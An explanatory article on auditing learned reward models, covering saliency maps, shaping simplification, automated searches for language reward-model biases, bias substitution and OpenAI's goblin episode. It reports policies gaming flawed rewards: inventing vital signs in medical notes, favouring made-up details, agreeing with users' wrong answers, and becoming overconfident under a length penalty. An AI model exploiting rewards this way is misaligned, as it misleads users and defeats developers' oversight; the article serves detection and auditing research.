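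These rewards are flawed before anyone trains a policy on them, and either a new environment or stronger optimisation in the same environment can expose the flaw. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical notes from doctor-patient conversations and used another language model to score their completeness. The scoring model gave too much credit to notes with invented vital signs, such as a made-up blood pressure. The researchers tried to correct it using eight typical notes, but this did not fix the problem because only 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 training updates, 19.8% did. The completeness score rose, while overall quality, as judged by a stronger language model, fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

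This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. In the gridworld and the medical notes, the measure already contained the error, but optimisation could make the situations where the error mattered much more common.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained on the true reward in a grid where the goal is always in the top left corner may learn to go to that corner, and keep going there after the goal has moved. This behaviour earns 0 under the true reward, so further training with the goal in its new place could correct it. With a wrong reward, the bad behaviour scores well, and further training reinforces it. The check that Tien and colleagues used can tell the two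 problems apart by comparing the returns that the bad behaviour and the intended behaviour get under the reward used in training.

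## Can an audit find these errors before a reward model is used?

Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs can show which features change a reward model's output, but not whether the change would affect a trained policy. An auditor checking the CoinFlipGoal model in TwoGoals would have found wrong outputs almost everywhere, yet the policies trained there did well. Michaud and colleagues call their methods "conservative" because these detect major differences along with many irrelevant ones.

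The tools can also miss real faults. Michaud and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security", since finding no faults does not guarantee a sound reward. A saliency map covers only the inputs an auditor chooses. For example, maps of ordinary grids would not show what happens when an object removes the goals.

### What a saliency map leaves open

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. Forty included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

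Atrey and colleagues then tested explanations of this kind in versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should follow the gap. But the highlight weakened when they shifted the bricks one way and strengthened when they shifted them the other way, so it also depended on the gap's location.

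In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's returns fell by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same, so nobody could have used them to tell which changes would reduce returns most.

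These experiments concern policies, but saliency maps of reward models have the same limitation. Atrey and colleagues concluded that researchers should use saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation. Michaud and colleagues did this in the gridworld, where they used the maps to form a guess and then tested it on hand-built transitions.

A different problem with hand-built transitions is that they may never occur. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore compared only behaviours that an agent could carry out. They took a stretch of the agent's behaviour, generated a different series of actions from the same starting state, and compared the average rewards. Their test environment was a small grid representing a burning building with people to rescue. A neural network standing in for a human user learned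 from these comparisons and then predicted the reward for new behaviour. The comparisons improved its predictions but did not make them perfect.

Restricting the comparisons to feasible behaviour can also leave errors undetected. No series of actions in CoinFlipGoal leads to a grid with two goals, so this method could not have exposed that model's fault without a change to the environment.

### Removing harmless differences before looking

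Jenner and Gleave tried to reduce the false alarms. A reward can look complicated merely because it includes potential shaping, which doesn't change which policies are best. They searched for the simplest reward that differs from the learned one only by potential shaping, and displayed that instead.

For example, a corridor might have a goal at one end and a true reward of 1 for reaching it. Shaping might then add 1 for every step towards the goal and subtract 1 for every step away, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. The step that reaches the goal would earn 2, and every other step would earn 1 or −1. If the auditor adds a second shaping term whose potential is the distance to the goal, each step towards the goal loses 1 and each step away gains 1. The reward is then 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, which is much easier to read.

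The search finds such a potential by using gradient descent to adjust Φ so that a chosen quantity is as small as possible. One option is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The search needs only the reward model's outputs, so it works for any type of network.

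Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, to simple rewards in 10 by 10 grids, and the search recovered rewards close to the originals. In two of three MountainCar tests, it recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant.

Learned rewards in MountainCar became noticeably simpler but stayed noisy, like those in the grids. Since the search worked well when shaping was the only complication, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. Such noise is stronger evidence of a fault than a strange-looking saliency map, because the search has already ruled out shaping, one harmless explanation.

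Even if an audit finds errors, it does not show that they matter, because noise in the reward can leave the best policy in a particular environment unchanged. Jenner and Gleave point out that shaping can make a policy easier or harder to learn, so two rewards that are equivalent in theory may train different policies in practice. Their plots are also limited. They could plot every transition in a small grid, but in MountainCar they plotted rewards only along expert behaviour, where errors about bad behaviour would not appear.

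### Searching for biases in language reward models

A language reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used other language models to form hypotheses about such a model and test them with counterfactuals:

1. Collect prompts on one topic, sample responses from several language models, and score them with the reward model.
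2. Give a language model the responses and scores, and have it propose features that are more common in high-scoring responses.
3. Have another language model rewrite responses with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible.
4. Calculate the average difference in score between the two versions, and record which version a judge prefers. The judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.
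5. Keep the most promising features, generate variations on them, and repeat.

Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score even though the judge prefers the version without it. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark for reward models. Their search found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed statistical tests on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

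The model often gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words. The search found this by accident, after one sampled response contained a typo. Typos and repeated words, by contrast, lowered the score. In the last round of the search, triple spaces raised the average score by 0.41, but the judge preferred responses with them in only 3% of comparisons.

Another finding is more serious. On questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, specific but false details about the event. These details raised the average score by 2.52, but the judge preferred answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. A chatbot trained on this reward would be rewarded for making things up. The search had found only a special case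 of this bias, and a person had to identify the general one.

Comparing responses to the same prompt also removes one kind of harmless difference. This is an inference from how such models are trained. A chatbot gives one response per prompt, so the episode has a single step, and potential shaping amounts to adding a constant b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

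π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding b(x) multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. It also cancels when an auditor subtracts one response's score from another's.

The comparison does not remove differences of scale, which affect the trained policy. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from the original. A score difference of 0.41 can therefore mean different things for different reward models.

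The audit also doesn't show what a trained policy will do. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn some of these biases, since ordinary chatbots hardly ever write with triple spaces, for example. The search can miss biases too. They tested its first stage by planting biases in a reward model, such as a preference for responses that open with "Sure". A language model could often propose the right feature even when other influences on the score were much stronger, but it did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature.

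### Explanations that fail when tested

A plausible explanation of why a reward model prefers a response is often wrong. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then tested whether adding the stated behaviour to the lower-scoring response raised its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered its score.

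On one reward model, the best explainer passed both tests 48.4% of the time. On two others, the best results were 41.4% and 45.3%. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, passed 35% to 38% of the time across the three models. Some failures may come from the rewriting, which can change too much or too little.

The explainer that reached 48.4% was 91.6% accurate at predicting which response the same reward model preferred. An auditor who checked explanations only by their predictions would therefore accept many that fail when someone changes the text. This is the same problem as with spurious features, but in the auditor's model of the reward instead of the reward itself.

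### Correcting one bias can produce another

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known biases. Four of the models were at or near the top of current benchmarks. The researchers also tried a simple correction, computing the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses with and without a feature, then removing the part of the activity in that direction.

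| Bias | What Fein and colleagues found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller bias |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged | Smaller penalty for hedging |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of an answer among the options | Less variation in three models |
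| Agreement with the user | Models favoured a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases where they could identify the right one | No clean removal |
| Writing style | Scores correlated weakly with resemblance to particular language models' writing | Resistant |

Fein and colleagues measured length bias using maths questions that each had three answers: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That explanation is likely but not certain, because the older and newer models also differ in other ways.

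Agreement with the user was harder to correct because agreeing is sometimes right. Corrections that made a model less likely to support a user's wrong answer also made it less likely to support a right one, or caused other problems.

A correction can also work on the targeted feature but make something else worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a trained policy in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model on a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four training runs for each.

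| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

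Lamparth and colleagues say that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. Hedges also take up space, so a model under pressure to be brief may simply have dropped them. Either way, an audit of the length bias alone would have missed the harm.

They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of audit data can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the auditor knows the true reward. In the proof, only the language model to be trained varies. The reward model, the correction and the audit data stay the same, so all the auditor's measurements are identical. The correction works with one starting model. With a second, it works but shifts a different bias. With a third, it replaces one bias with another without improving quality, and with a fourth, it lowers quality without shifting other biases.

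To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to compare policies optimised on the original reward with policies optimised on the corrected one, and measure features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough of this evidence.

Their re-test of one published length correction shows that audit scores can be misleading. Across all prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative in all four newer reward models, and in three it was stronger than before the correction. Training depends on the comparison within each prompt, so the correction had introduced a bias against length that was not visible in the overall figure.

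### How much of a bias reaches the policy

The size of a bias in a reward model is also a poor guide to its size in the trained policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a bias that rewarded a distinctive kind of response more when a trigger document was present. The extra reward was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the effect in the policy was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% as large. The penalty for moving away from the original policy may explain the reduction.

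A bias can also spread beyond the situations in which the reward applied, as it did in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

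The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the playful personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

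This comparison is weaker evidence than rewriting a response to add a goblin would be, because the outputs may have differed in other ways. The percentage measures how often outputs with the words scored higher, not how much higher. But the other evidence supports the same conclusion, and the reward fits the pattern of a spurious feature, because its designers wanted playfulness and creature words tended to appear with it.

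OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the personality training, and says that reusing the model's own outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. An audit of the reward could have found the preference for goblins, but it could not have shown that the policy would carry that preference into other conversations.

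The audit also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward from training, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. The investigators knew which words to look for because users and staff had reported them. Without those reports, auditors checking the reward before training would have had to guess that they should test for goblins.

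### What an auditor can do

An auditor can start by collecting hypotheses from saliency maps, simplified rewards, language models that compare high- and low-scoring responses, and user complaints. Using several of these sources helps because each depends on the examples at hand. A feature that appears in none of those examples will probably be missed.

Each hypothesis then needs a counterfactual test. For a language model, this means adding the feature to some responses and removing it from others while keeping the prompt fixed. Wang and colleagues used three language models for the final rewrites, so that the quirks of any one model were less likely to explain the result. A person should still read some of the pairs, because a rewrite can change the meaning or tone along with the feature. A successful test shows that the feature affects the score, but not that a policy will exploit it.

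The auditor should also vary the environment in ways that could happen in use. In a grid, that could mean more goals, no goals or new objects. For a chatbot, it means different topics and personalities. Skywork-V2-8B, for instance, favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, so testing only the broad mix would have missed this. However, this check covers only the changes someone thinks of, and some of the errors it finds will be harmless.

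The most direct check is to train fresh policies on the reward, as McKinney and colleagues did with HalfCheetah. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models. Sampling many responses from each starting model and keeping those with the highest reward takes less compute. With either method, the auditor should measure quality independently of the reward model, and at least track length, confidence and agreement with the user. If a policy behaves badly, comparing learned returns, as Tien and colleagues did, helps show whether the reward or the training is at fault.

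This costs more than the other checks and can still miss errors. A short training run may not reach the rare responses that a longer one would find, and a habit can develop in a feature that nobody is measuring. Testing one training run would also miss the effects of developers reusing a policy's outputs to train the next model, which is one way the goblins may have spread.
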